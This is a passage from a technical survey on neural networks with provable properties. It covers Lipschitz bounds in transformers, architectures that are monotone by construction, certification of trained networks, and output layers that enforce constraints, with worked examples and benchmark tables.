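For r = 1 this rate is 1, for r = 10 it is 67, and for r = 100 it is 6,667. No single constant covers every r, and Kim and colleagues prove this for attention in general. The rate is unbounded because attention multiplies the items together. Softmax, which turns the products into weights, is not the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its constant is only one half.

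Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded input domain. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs restricts little in practice, since a transformer's input space is finite. But a finite constant can still be too large to certify anything. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the sequence length.

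Kim and colleagues replace the product xᵢxⱼ with the negative squared distance between the two items, after transforming both with the same matrix. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant even on an unbounded domain, but their bound on it in the Euclidean norm still grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) enforces a Lipschitz bound on the whole network throughout training. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On internet text, one with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary transformer's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a gap of 10 between the top two logits would certify a radius of about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The network's true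 Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, but a certificate requires a proven bound.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz bounds more useful in transformers for keeping training stable. For images, one workaround is to replace attention with shifts. LipNeXt does this, as does LipShiFT, which *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) mentions. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a method that bounds how much each layer responds to edits of the input. A single run of the network then certifies how many edits can be made to the text without changing its classification.

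## Networks that are monotone by construction

Monotonicity limits the direction in which a network's output can change, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits how fast it can change. Since checking a trained ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, Wurm considers it reasonable to choose an architecture that is monotone whatever its weights, which makes the check unnecessary. However, such an architecture may be unable to represent some monotone functions that the task requires.

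### Non-negative weights

The simplest method is to forbid negative weights. A neuron computes σ(w·x + b), where b is a constant called the bias and σ is a nondecreasing activation function such as ReLU. If no weight in w is negative, raising an input can't lower the weighted sum, so it can't lower the neuron's output. The next layer receives values that have risen or stayed the same, so the same argument applies to every layer up to the final output. Ordinary gradient descent still works if the program trains an unrestricted number v for each weight and uses v² or |v| as the weight. Inputs that don't need a monotone effect on the output can keep negative weights in the first layer.

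With ReLU, such a network is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This is because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function keeps it convex, since ReLU is convex and never decreases. A convex function that is rising can get steeper as an input increases, but it can't level off. Many real relationships do level off, such as the crop yield curve x(2 − x) from an earlier section, which flattens as the dose goes from 0 to 1.

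*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of √x between 0 and 1. Every such network N, however many neurons or layers it has, differs from √x by at least 1/8 somewhere in that range. Suppose the error is at most c everywhere. Then N(0) ≤ c and N(1) ≤ 1 + c, so by convexity N(1/4) ≤ 1/4 + c. But √(1/4) is 1/2, so N(1/4) must also be at least 1/2 − c. Both can be true only if c is at least 1/8. The same argument at x = 1/2 gives the same limit for the yield curve.

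### Activations that level off

One remedy is a non-convex activation, such as a threshold, which outputs 1 when the neuron's weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that a four-layer network with threshold neurons and non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function on the unit cube as closely as desired.

Two layers are not enough once there are two inputs. Suppose the output should be 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). These values don't conflict with monotonicity. A neuron that is off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1) has a threshold of at most w₁ + w₂. Either 2w₁ or 2w₂ is at least that large, so the neuron is also on at (2, 0) or at (0, 2). The increases at those two points therefore add up to at least 1, and the output can't be 0 at both. (Mikulincer and Reichman's own example leaves out (0, 0), but two neurons and an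 output bias of −1 can fit the other three points.)

The four-layer network may have to be very large. For five inputs, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an error of 0.1, Mikulincer and Reichman's construction uses about 39 million neurons. They also prove that for some monotone functions, the number of neurons in a monotone threshold network must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs, while a polynomial number is enough for an ordinary threshold network. Negative weights can therefore reduce the number of neurons needed, even when the function is monotone.

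Gradient descent can't train threshold neurons, because their slope is zero almost everywhere, so engineers have mostly used smooth activations that level off on both sides, such as the sigmoid. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes two drawbacks of these activations. Poorly chosen starting weights can leave many neurons in their flat range, where they learn slowly. The network's output is also bounded, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the data.

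Their solution uses activations that level off on only one side. ReLU is flat on the left, and its mirror image, min(0, z), is flat on the right. Alternating the two gives functions that level off at both ends, such as

1 + min(0, max(0, x) − 1),

which is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of this kind can approximate any monotone function. Another option is to keep ReLU throughout and require every weight to be zero or less. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) equals min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off. Each layer reverses the direction of change, so an even number of layers gives an increasing function, and four are again enough to approximate any monotone function. Both results are about what such networks can represent and don't guarantee that training will find a good approximation.

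### Min-max networks and lattices

Min-max networks, which Joseph Sill introduced in the 1990s, avoid convexity in another way. They compute several groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, take the largest value in each group, and output the smallest of these maxima. Neither step can turn an increasing function into a decreasing one. The maximum lets the function get steeper and the minimum lets it level off. For the yield curve, three groups with one line each already give a good fit:

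min(5x/3 + 1/36, x + 1/4, x/3 + 25/36).

This is never more than 0.028 above the curve, whereas a convex function must be wrong by at least 0.125 somewhere.

Sill proved that min-max networks can approximate every monotone function on the unit cube. But Liu, Han and colleagues say in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) that these networks don't work well in practice. One likely reason is that a single linear function determines the output at any input, so each training example adjusts only that function. Christian Igel's 2024 version replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations.

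A lattice stores output values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. With two inputs between 0 and 1 and a stored value θ at each corner of the square, the slope in x₁ is

(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

The function is therefore monotone in x₁ exactly when θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁. Training can enforce these linear inequalities exactly, and inputs that need not be monotone add none. A fine enough grid can approximate any continuous monotone function, but the number of stored values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 28 inputs, storing one value per corner already requires about 268 million values. Deep lattice networks avoid this by combining many small lattices. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that lattice methods are used in commercial ranking systems. It also mentions a design that obtains an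 increasing function by integrating a network whose output is always positive.

### Two designs from 2026

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a learnable curve on each connection instead of a single weight, and each neuron adds up the curves' values. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, make every curve increasing. Each curve is a spline, a smooth chain of polynomial pieces, and it rises if every coefficient in its list is larger than the one before. The network stores unrestricted numbers ω₁, ω₂, ω₃ and so on, and computes the coefficients as

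ω₁, ω₁ + e^ω₂, ω₁ + e^ω₂ + e^ω₃, …

The powers of e are always positive, so the order is correct for every setting of the stored numbers. The correct order makes a spline increasing only within its grid, because a standard spline of this type returns to zero further out. So the guarantee for the whole network also requires each layer's inputs to lie within its grid. Krasnov and colleagues list the lack of an adjustable grid range as a limitation.

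Their main theorem is about encoders, which turn an input into a list of features, and does not establish which functions the network can approximate. Suppose an encoder with N features separates the data into ball-shaped clusters, and k of the features are not monotone. Then some monotone encoder separates the same clusters with N + k features. The proof splits each non-monotone feature into an increasing part and a decreasing part. The new encoder reverses the decreasing part and outputs the two parts as separate features.

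Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, extend the min-max network. Their max-monotone network computes

N(x) = the smallest of N₀(g₀(x)), N₁(g₁(x)), …, N_J(g_J(x)).

Here g₀(x) is the largest coordinate of x, and each of the other g's is the maximum of a group of linear functions with non-negative weights. N₀, N₁ and so on are small monotone networks, each with a single input. Alavi and colleagues prove that this form can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on the unit cube.

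They use it to prove that systems such as road networks stay safe. The proof needs a function B that is at most δ at every starting state, greater than δ at every unsafe state, and never rises from δ or less to more than δ as the system moves from a state x to the next state s(x). If B and s are both monotone, one check covers a whole box of states. Let l be the box's lowest corner and u its highest, and suppose that

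if B(l) ≤ δ, then B(s(u)) ≤ δ.

Any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ also has B(l) ≤ δ, because l is no higher than x. The check then gives B(s(u)) ≤ δ, and B(s(x)) can't be larger than B(s(u)).

With this method, Alavi and colleagues certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in 787 seconds, using 13,666 samples from a simulator. An earlier counterexample-guided method did not finish within 12 hours on a population model with just three variables. The guarantee depends on the system itself being monotone, which has to be established from knowledge of its physics.

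### Adding a linear term

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, turn a Lipschitz bound into monotonicity. They start with a network g whose slope in each input never exceeds λ in size, and define

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen inputs).

If a chosen input rises by t and the others stay the same, g can fall by at most λt. The added term rises by λt, so f can't fall. The slope of f in a chosen input is always between 0 and 2λ. The other inputs get no added term, so the slope of f in each of them can be anywhere from −λ to λ, and f can rise or fall as they increase.

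For example, let λ = 1, choose only x₁, and let g(x₁, x₂) = −|x₁ − x₂|. Then

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − |x₁ − x₂|.

With x₂ fixed at 0.5, the output is −0.1 at x₁ = 0.2, rises to 0.5 at x₁ = 0.5 and stays there. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can't produce a curve that levels off like this. With x₁ fixed at 0.5, the output is 0.2 at x₂ = 0.2, 0.5 at x₂ = 0.5 and 0.1 at x₂ = 0.9, so it first rises and then falls.

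Kitouni and colleagues bound g in the 1-norm, which measures distance by adding up the absolute changes in all inputs. This is equivalent to limiting each slope of g separately. A Euclidean bound of λ would also make f monotone, although they say that the construction works only with the 1-norm. However, the Euclidean bound would exclude many monotone functions because it limits all the slopes jointly. With λ = 1 and two chosen inputs, for example, the two slopes of f would always add up to at least 2 − √2, or about 0.59, so f could never be flat in both inputs at once.

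The output is flat in a chosen input only where g falls at the maximum rate. ReLU networks with bounded layers have difficulty maintaining that rate, so Kitouni and colleagues use the sorting activations described in the previous section. According to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, the proof that such networks can approximate every monotone function with bounded slopes covers one way of limiting the weights, but not the simpler way the researchers used in practice.

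The engineer also has to choose λ. If it is too small, the network can't follow steep parts of the true function. In *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024) object that choosing λ requires knowing the function's Lipschitz constant beforehand, and that the limit severely restricts the weights of deep networks. The engineer can try several values of λ on held-out data, but larger values weaken the guarantee on how much a small input change can affect the output.

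### Gaps in the training data

Kitouni and colleagues tested the construction on samples from the curve log(x), adding noise that grew with x and removing the data from one region. The missing region lay either beyond the last training point, so the network had to extrapolate, or between two groups of points, so it had to interpolate. They trained both unconstrained and monotone networks, each from ten random initializations.

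The unconstrained networks followed the noise and rose and fell even where there were data. Beyond the last point, their direction depended mostly on the noise in the final one or two samples. Between the two groups of points, their behaviour was even harder to predict. The monotone networks never fell, even when the last few samples suggested a downward trend, and their curves were much smoother.

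The results are plots without error figures, and monotonicity alone gives little assurance of accuracy. It does limit the output in a gap between two groups of points. If the network is correct at x = 2 and x = 4, its values in between must lie between log 2 and log 4, or 0.69 and 1.39. Beyond the last point, monotonicity sets only a lower limit. With λ = 1, the slope can be anything from 0 to 2, so the output may rise by 0 to 10 between x = 5 and x = 10, while log(x) rises by 0.69. With many inputs, even gaps between data points may have no useful limits, because monotonicity relates two points only when the inputs outside the chosen group are the same in both.

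The test also doesn't separate the effects of monotonicity and limited slope. The monotone networks had both constraints, and the slope limit probably accounts for much of their smoothness.

### Starting from an unrestricted network

Engineers can instead train an ordinary network and prove that it is monotone. Liu and colleagues do this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose slope in an input is a sum over the neurons that are on. For the network with a dip from the section on unseen inputs,

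f(x) = x − 2·max(0, x − 0.2) + 2·max(0, x − 0.3),

the slope between 0 and 1 is 1 − 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are 1 if the corresponding neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A solver for mixed-integer programming, which handles whole-number and continuous variables together, finds the smallest slope that any input in the domain can produce. Here it is −1, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the check fails.

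During training, Liu and colleagues add a penalty for negative slopes at 1,024 inputs, drawn at random from the whole domain at each step. If the trained network fails the check, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. They also try to keep a small safety margin, but their printed formula would allow slightly negative slopes, so it is probably a misprint.

With 100 hidden neurons, the check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Deeper networks are much harder to check. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons each contain 8,000 paths, and a direct check would need a variable for every path. Liu and colleagues therefore divide a deep network into two-layer blocks and train every block to be monotone. This rules out networks that are monotone only as a whole, but it is still less restrictive than requiring non-negative weights. In one certified network, the product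 of the weights was negative along 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output.

For smooth activations, Liu and colleagues bound the activation's slope above and below with step functions, which the solver can handle. Polo-Molina and colleagues certify such networks without mixed-integer programming. They apply the method of finitely many checks, described in an earlier section, to the slope of the output. Their method can't certify a function with a flat stretch, because checking a point where the slope is zero doesn't certify any region around it. One use of certification is in banking, where EU rules require internal credit-risk models to give plausible and intuitive estimates.

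In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) accept that the trained network may not be monotone and correct its outputs during use. For an input x, a solver searches all inputs in the domain whose monotone coordinates are no higher than those of x and whose other coordinates are the same. The system returns the network's largest output among them. Raising a monotone coordinate only adds inputs to the search, so the corrected output can't fall. In the example above, it stays at 0.2 from x = 0.2 until the original function reaches 0.2 again at x = 0.4. The corrected function is monotone over the whole domain, but every prediction requires a search.

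They also use the searches in training. For a regression task, the solver finds the worst violations above and below each training point. The program labels these inputs and the training point with the average of the network's predictions for them, then trains the network again. On average, this removed 62% of the violations at test points, so a guarantee still requires the correction during use.

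The table shows their results for predicting the fuel consumption of cars, house prices in Boston and heart disease. The first two columns give mean squared errors.

| Method | Cars, three monotone inputs | Houses, monotone in crime rate | Heart disease, two monotone inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9.33 | 14.37 | 85% |
| Ordinary network, corrected during use | 9.63 | 14.02 | 85% |
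| Counterexample training and correction | 8.81 | 11.07 | 86% |
| Min-max network | 10.14 | 25.89 | 75% |
| Deep lattice network | 13.34 | 12.06 | 86% |

The correction hardly changed the errors, although it was often needed. For 53% of the test cars, the solver could find a violation by changing only the engine displacement. In the heart disease data, the figure was 99% when the solver could change both monotone inputs. The network for cars had only three layers of 12 neurons, and each correction added a few seconds at most. Searching the whole domain for the worst violating pair took 48 minutes for a single monotone input. Sivaraman and colleagues report that prediction times grow with the size of the network, which makes the method unsuitable for large networks or very fast decisions.

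### Benchmark results up to 2026

Later papers reused the datasets of Liu and colleagues. One of them, COMPAS, contains the records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, and the task is to predict who will commit another crime within two years. The predicted risk should not fall as the number of earlier offences rises. The other two tasks are to predict loan defaults and the number of comments on blog posts. Krasnov and colleagues collected most of the later figures in the table.

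| Method | Year | COMPAS, accuracy | Loans, accuracy | Blog comments, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 2020 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 0.168 |
| Min-max network | 2020 | 67.8% | 64.9% | 0.163 |
| Deep lattice network | 2020 | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 |
| Mixed-integer certification | 2020 | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.158 |
| Added linear term | 2023 | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.160 |
| Mixed activations | 2023 | 69.2% | 65.3% | 0.156 |
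| Smooth min-max network | 2024 | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.192 |
| Earlier monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network | 2025 | 69.0% | 65.3% | 0.155 |
| Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network of Krasnov and colleagues | 2026 | 69.6% | 65.5% | 0.154 |

The newer designs score slightly higher, but the differences are small. The COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The network with an added linear term had 37 parameters on COMPAS, compared with 23,112 for the certified network, which suggests that the task doesn't require a complicated function. On the blog data, the choice of inputs mattered more than the design. The smooth min-max network's error fell from 0.192 to 0.154 when it used only a few important inputs.

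On a fourth task, detecting disease from chest X-rays and patient data, the certified network had the best accuracy in the 2020 comparison, 66.3%, but only because Liu and colleagues also trained the network that processes the images. When they kept that network fixed, as they had to for the lattices, accuracy was 62.3%, below the deep lattice network's 65.4%. With the image network fixed, the added linear term later reached 67.6%, the smooth min-max network 67.9% and the 2026 network 67.7%.

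### When the constraint helps accuracy

Monotonicity can improve accuracy when the true relationship is monotone and the data are few or noisy, because it excludes functions that fit the noise. Even without the correction during use, counterexample training reduced the error from 9.33 to 8.63 on the car dataset, which has only 398 examples, and from 14.37 to 11.66 on the house dataset. These are averages over three splits of the data with large variation between them, so the gain for cars in particular is uncertain. Stronger enforcement did not always help. When Sivaraman and colleagues selected the retrained network with the fewest violations, its corrected predictions were worse than those of the original network.

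Krasnov and colleagues report a far larger benefit on artificial data generated from increasing polynomials. With six inputs, an unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold network had an error of 16,063, compared with 0.05 for the monotone one. But the correct values all lie between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The unconstrained network's training evidently failed, so the comparison is little evidence of how much monotonicity helps.

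The constraint reduces accuracy when the property is false, as with overfertilized fields, but it can also reduce accuracy when the property is true, for example because the form of network is too restrictive or hard to train. In predicting house prices, which should rise with the number of rooms, the min-max network had an error of 30.88, compared with 14.37 for the ordinary network.

Another cause is requiring a network to be monotone when it has to invert a monotone function, since the inverse may not be monotone. Krasnov and colleagues generated images of a bright spot in which no pixel gets darker as the spot's width, height or overall brightness increases. They trained an encoder to recover these three quantities from the image and a decoder to rebuild the image from them. With both parts monotone, the recovered quantities matched the true ones much better than with unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold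 networks, but the reconstruction error was 12.1 instead of 5.8. A monotone encoder can't recover the width exactly, because the correct width sometimes falls when a pixel gets brighter. For example, if the centre of the spot gets brighter and the surrounding pixels stay the same, the spot must be narrower.

Worse performance on the available data is sometimes acceptable in exchange for monotonicity. LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, uses a network with an added linear term to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. The physicists want the network's output to rise with the distance a particle travels before it decays. In the simulated training data, very large distances come mostly from unwanted events, such as particles striking the detector, so an ordinary network learned to reject events with large distances and would therefore also reject unknown long-lived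 particles.

In a simplified version with two inputs, the monotone network accepted real decays at a nearly constant rate for all lifetimes above a few picoseconds. Across all lifetimes, it accepted a few percent fewer real decays than the ordinary network. LHCb considers this a good tradeoff because the rare long-lived particles are often more interesting than a larger sample of common ones.

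## Output layers that enforce a constraint at every input

When a property limits the output at each input separately, engineers can enforce it without changing the rest of the network by adding a final layer that replaces any forbidden output with an allowed one. Every output passes through this layer, so the property holds at every input, whatever the weights and however far the input is from the training data. Monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds relate the outputs at two inputs, so guaranteeing them takes an architecture that restricts the whole network.

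### Moving an output into the allowed set

Take a single linear inequality, a·y ≤ b, on the network's list of outputs y. The coefficients a and the limit b can depend on the input x. If y violates the inequality, the nearest allowed point lies straight back along a. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, write this projection as

P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

If the inequality already holds, the maximum is zero and the layer leaves y unchanged. Suppose the rule is y₁ ≥ x·y₂, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1, a raw output of (3, 5) gives a·y = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer moves the output to (4, 4).

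Engineers can add the layer after training, but Min and Azizan train the network with the layer in place so that the weights adapt to the corrections. The gradient passes through the layer unchanged when the raw output satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, the layer removes the gradient's component along a, because moving the raw output in that direction does not change the corrected output.

This can stall training. In one demonstration, a network had two outputs, an upper limit of 0.9 on the second, and a single training example with the target (−0.5, 0.5). The raw second output started above 0.9, so the layer returned 0.9, which was 0.4 too high. Small changes to the raw output didn't change the returned value, so training got stuck. A learning rate ten times as high solved the problem. Adding another training example also solved it, because that example's gradient changed the shared weights.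 If there are as many constraints as outputs and the raw output violates all of them, the layer passes back no gradient. Min and Azizan suggest training without the layer for the first few epochs, with a penalty on violations, so that most raw outputs are already inside the allowed set when the layer is added.

### A clamped drone controller

The gliding drone's controller, whose output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, must return at least 0.187 when the drone is far above the line y = −x. Write h = x + y for the drone's height above the line, and count h ≥ 2 as far above. The simplest correction to a trained network f is

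g = max(f, 0.187) if h ≥ 2, and g = f otherwise.

This layer satisfies the rule at every input, which Kessler and colleagues could not prove for any of their trained networks. The slanted region is not a problem because the layer only has to compute h for the input it receives.

However, the correction can introduce a new fault. If f is 0.181 on both sides of h = 2, the corrected output jumps by 0.006, half its range, as the drone crosses that height. Flinkow and colleagues also want the controller to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.3 close to the line. Under that limit, two outputs can differ by 0.006 only if their inputs are at least 0.02 apart, so closer pairs of inputs on opposite sides of h = 2 can violate it, even if f satisfies the limit everywhere.

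A lower limit that rises gradually avoids the jump:

- floor(h) = 0.181 for h ≤ 1
- floor(h) = 0.181 + 0.006·(h − 1) for h between 1 and 2
- floor(h) = 0.187 for h ≥ 2.

The controller now returns max(f, floor(h)). The maximum of two functions is never steeper than the steeper one, and the floor changes by at most 0.0085 per metre that the drone moves. So if f stays within the steepness limit of 0.3, the corrected controller does too. Something else, such as a Lipschitz-bounded architecture, still has to enforce the limit on f.

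The transition has to lie outside the region h ≥ 2, or the rule would fail in part of that region. It therefore changes outputs between h = 1 and h = 2, and the engineer must check the rules that apply there. Close to the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output should be between 0.184 and 0.19. Just above the line, when the drone is moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output should be at most 0.187. The floor never exceeds 0.187, so raising an output to the floor can't break either rule. If the limit for a fast-moving drone were 0.185 instead, the floor would exceed it from about h = 1.67 upwards, and at h = 2 no output could satisfy both that limit and the rule for h ≥ 2.

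### Several linear constraints

Correcting for one constraint can break another, so several constraints need a joint correction. Min and Azizan write them as l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and A, l and u can all depend on the input. Their layer computes

P(y) = y + A⁺ · [max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Since A·A⁺ is the identity matrix, each violated constraint ends up exactly at its limit, and the others keep their values. The result isn't always the nearest allowed point. With the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3, a raw output of (2, 0) becomes (1, 1), although (1, 0) is allowed and closer.

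The formula requires that, at every input, some output satisfies all the constraints, and that no row of A is a linear combination of the others. A therefore can't have more rows than there are outputs. Restricting two outputs to a triangle takes three rows, so the formula doesn't cover it. For such cases, and for convex sets with curved boundaries, Min and Azizan propose running a numerical solver inside the layer to find the nearest allowed point, which takes more computation.

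They also prove that the layer does not reduce what the network can represent. If A varies continuously over a closed, bounded input domain and ordinary networks can approximate a function that satisfies the constraints, then networks with the layer can too. The correction multiplies the distance to the true function by at most 1 + 2‖A⁺‖·‖A‖. For projection to the nearest point of a convex set, the factor is 1, so the correction never increases the error if the true answer is in the set. The joint formula can increase the error. In the example above, if the right answer is (1, −1), the raw output is 1.4 away from it and the corrected output is 2 away.

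In one experiment, networks learned a function on the interval from −2 to 2 under limits that varied with x. The table compares training on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 with training on points from the whole interval. DC3, an earlier method, reduces violations with a fixed number of gradient steps.

| Method | Squared error, middle only | Largest violation | Squared error, whole interval | Largest violation |
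|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalty on violations | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The layer greatly reduced the error where there were no data, but the constraints already gave much of the information about the correct output. At x = −2 they require an output of at least 5, exactly the true function's value, and at x = 2 they require an output of at most −1.5, where the true value is −2. When the data covered the whole interval, the layer removed the violations but did not improve accuracy.

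Constraining each output can also keep a whole path safe. Min and Azizan steered a simulated wheeled vehicle around two obstacles. For each obstacle, they used a barrier function, which is non-negative only at safe states, and limited how fast it could fall as it approached zero. This limit is linear in the vehicle's two accelerations, so the layer can enforce it at every moment. The resulting paths had no violations and averaged 519 on the control objective, where lower is better. A standard method that stays as close as possible to a fixed controller was also safe but scored 948. An unconstrained network scored 422 but violated the limits. The safety guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are correct.

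### Allowed sets with gaps

Many rules contain an "or", which can make the allowed set non-convex. The ACAS Xu rule is an example, since "clear of conflict" only has to score below one of the other four advisories. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents the disjunctive refinement layer, which handles linear inequalities combined in any way with "and", "or" and "not".

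The layer corrects the outputs one after another, in an order the engineer chooses. Before training, a program works backwards through this order and derives what the earlier outputs must satisfy so that the later ones still have an allowed value. For example, the rules might require y₅ to be at least y₁ and at most y₄, and also at least y₃ if it exceeds y₂. From these rules, the program derives, among other things, that y₁ can't exceed y₄. During use, the layer moves each output to its nearest allowed value, given the outputs it has already corrected.

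The order can matter a great deal. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 1,200 and the other advisories score 900, 950, 1,000 and 1,100, where lower scores are better. If "clear of conflict" comes last, the layer lowers its score to just below 1,100. If it comes first and the advisory scoring 900 comes last, the layer raises that advisory's score to just above 1,200, which moves it from best to worst.

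Gaps in the allowed set also cause jumps. In the example with five outputs, if the first four are 1, 2, 4 and 5, then y₅ must lie in [1, 2] or [4, 5]. The layer changes a raw value of 2.9 to 2 and a raw value of 3.1 to 4. A different correction could move the jump but not remove it. If the allowed set is the same at every input and has separate pieces, a continuous function on a connected domain must stay within one piece, for the same reason that a network can't change labels without a boundary between them.

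Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on five programs that generate artificial tables of data, using five real datasets. One rule required houses in two particular ZIP codes to cost more than $400,000. Without the layer, between 7% and 100% of the generated rows broke at least one rule, depending on the program and dataset, and the layer reduced this to zero in every case. They also trained classifiers on the artificial data and tested them on real data. The layer improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in 19 of 20 comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.039 to 0.253, and in the other comparison the score fell from 0.196 to 0.163. Discarding the rows that broke a rule lowered the score in 17 of the 20 comparisons. On the housing data, where every row broke a rule, discarding produced no usable rows in 24 hours.

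### Removing forbidden answers from a probability distribution

For classifiers with several labels, the rules are often logical, such as "every cat is an animal". If the score for "animal" is lower than the score for "cat", a layer can enforce this rule by raising the "animal" score to match. CCN+, a framework from 2024, builds logical constraints between labels into the output layer. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues note in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) that CCN, the forerunner of CCN+, could handle only certain families of constraints.

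Their own semantic probabilistic layer accepts any formula that combines yes-or-no labels with "and", "or" and "not". It gives each combination of labels y the probability

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

where q is the network's original distribution, c is 1 for allowed combinations and 0 for all others, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and, independently, "animal" a probability of 0.4. Its most likely combination is a cat that is not an animal, at 0.42. Removing this combination leaves a total of 0.58, and dividing by that makes "cat and animal" the most likely answer, at 0.28/0.58, or 48%. With many labels, listing all the combinations is impossible, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the rules and the distribution into compact circuits that can compute the sum. For complicated rules the circuits themselves can become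 very large.

The table shows how often the answers were valid and how often they were exactly right. The tasks were to find the shortest path through a small grid, predict how people rank types of sushi, and find the path with the lowest total weight across maps from the game Warcraft. The penalty method trains the network to give invalid answers a low probability.

| Task | Ordinary network, valid / right | Penalty, valid / right | Semantic probabilistic layer, valid / right |
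|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% / 5.6% | 75.2% / 28.5% | 100% / 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% / 1.0% | 69.8% / 15.0% | 100% / 20.8% |
| Warcraft path | 56.9% / 55.0% | 61.2% / 59.4% | 100% / 78.2% |

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to continuous outputs with a probabilistic algebraic layer. The network produces a probability density made of polynomials. The layer sets the density to zero outside the allowed set and divides it by its integral over the allowed set. For example, cutting a triangle of area 0.5 out of a square of area 4 raises a uniform density from 0.25 to about 0.286 on the remaining area.

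The layer computes the integral exactly by dividing the allowed set into triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions. It does most of this work once, before training, because the allowed set is the same for every input. This step took 17 seconds on an intricate two-dimensional map. Computation grows with the number of output dimensions, the degree of the polynomials and the complexity of the allowed set.

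Kurscheidt and colleagues used the layer to predict where pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Stanford campus would go next, from part of their path in aerial video. They marked buildings and other obstacles as forbidden. On two scenes, networks that predict a mixture of Gaussian distributions assigned between 14% and 21% of their probability to forbidden areas. DeepSeaProbLog, which trains the network to keep probability inside the allowed area, assigned 49% and 36% to forbidden areas before discarding forbidden samples. The layer assigned none to forbidden areas, and it typically gave the true positions a higher density than the other methods did.

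A system that uses these predictions must still choose a position carefully. If a pedestrian may pass a building on the left or on the right, the average of the two positions can lie inside the building, even though the distribution assigns the building zero probability.

### Allowed sets that are empty, unknown or too wide

Each of these layers needs at least one allowed output at every input. The disjunctive refinement layer detects contradictory rules during construction. When the rules depend on the input, as in the drone example, the engineer has to show that they don't conflict anywhere in the domain.

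The layer must also be able to compute the allowed set from the input. This is easy for "pitch down when h is at least 2" because the position is one of the controller's inputs. For "always report a pedestrian when the image contains one", the layer would first have to determine which images contain pedestrians. A second network could do this, but the guarantee would then be only as good as that network, as with Xie and colleagues' learned preconditions.

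A corrected output can satisfy the constraint and still be wrong. With the semantic probabilistic layer, 62.4% of the grid paths were valid but not the shortest. Such errors are sometimes minor, as Ahmed and colleagues report that the wrong Warcraft paths had nearly as low a total weight as the best ones. They can also be serious, since a drone controller that always returns 0.187 satisfies all the rules above, including the Lipschitz limit, but never steers the drone.

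### Why monotonicity needs more than an output layer

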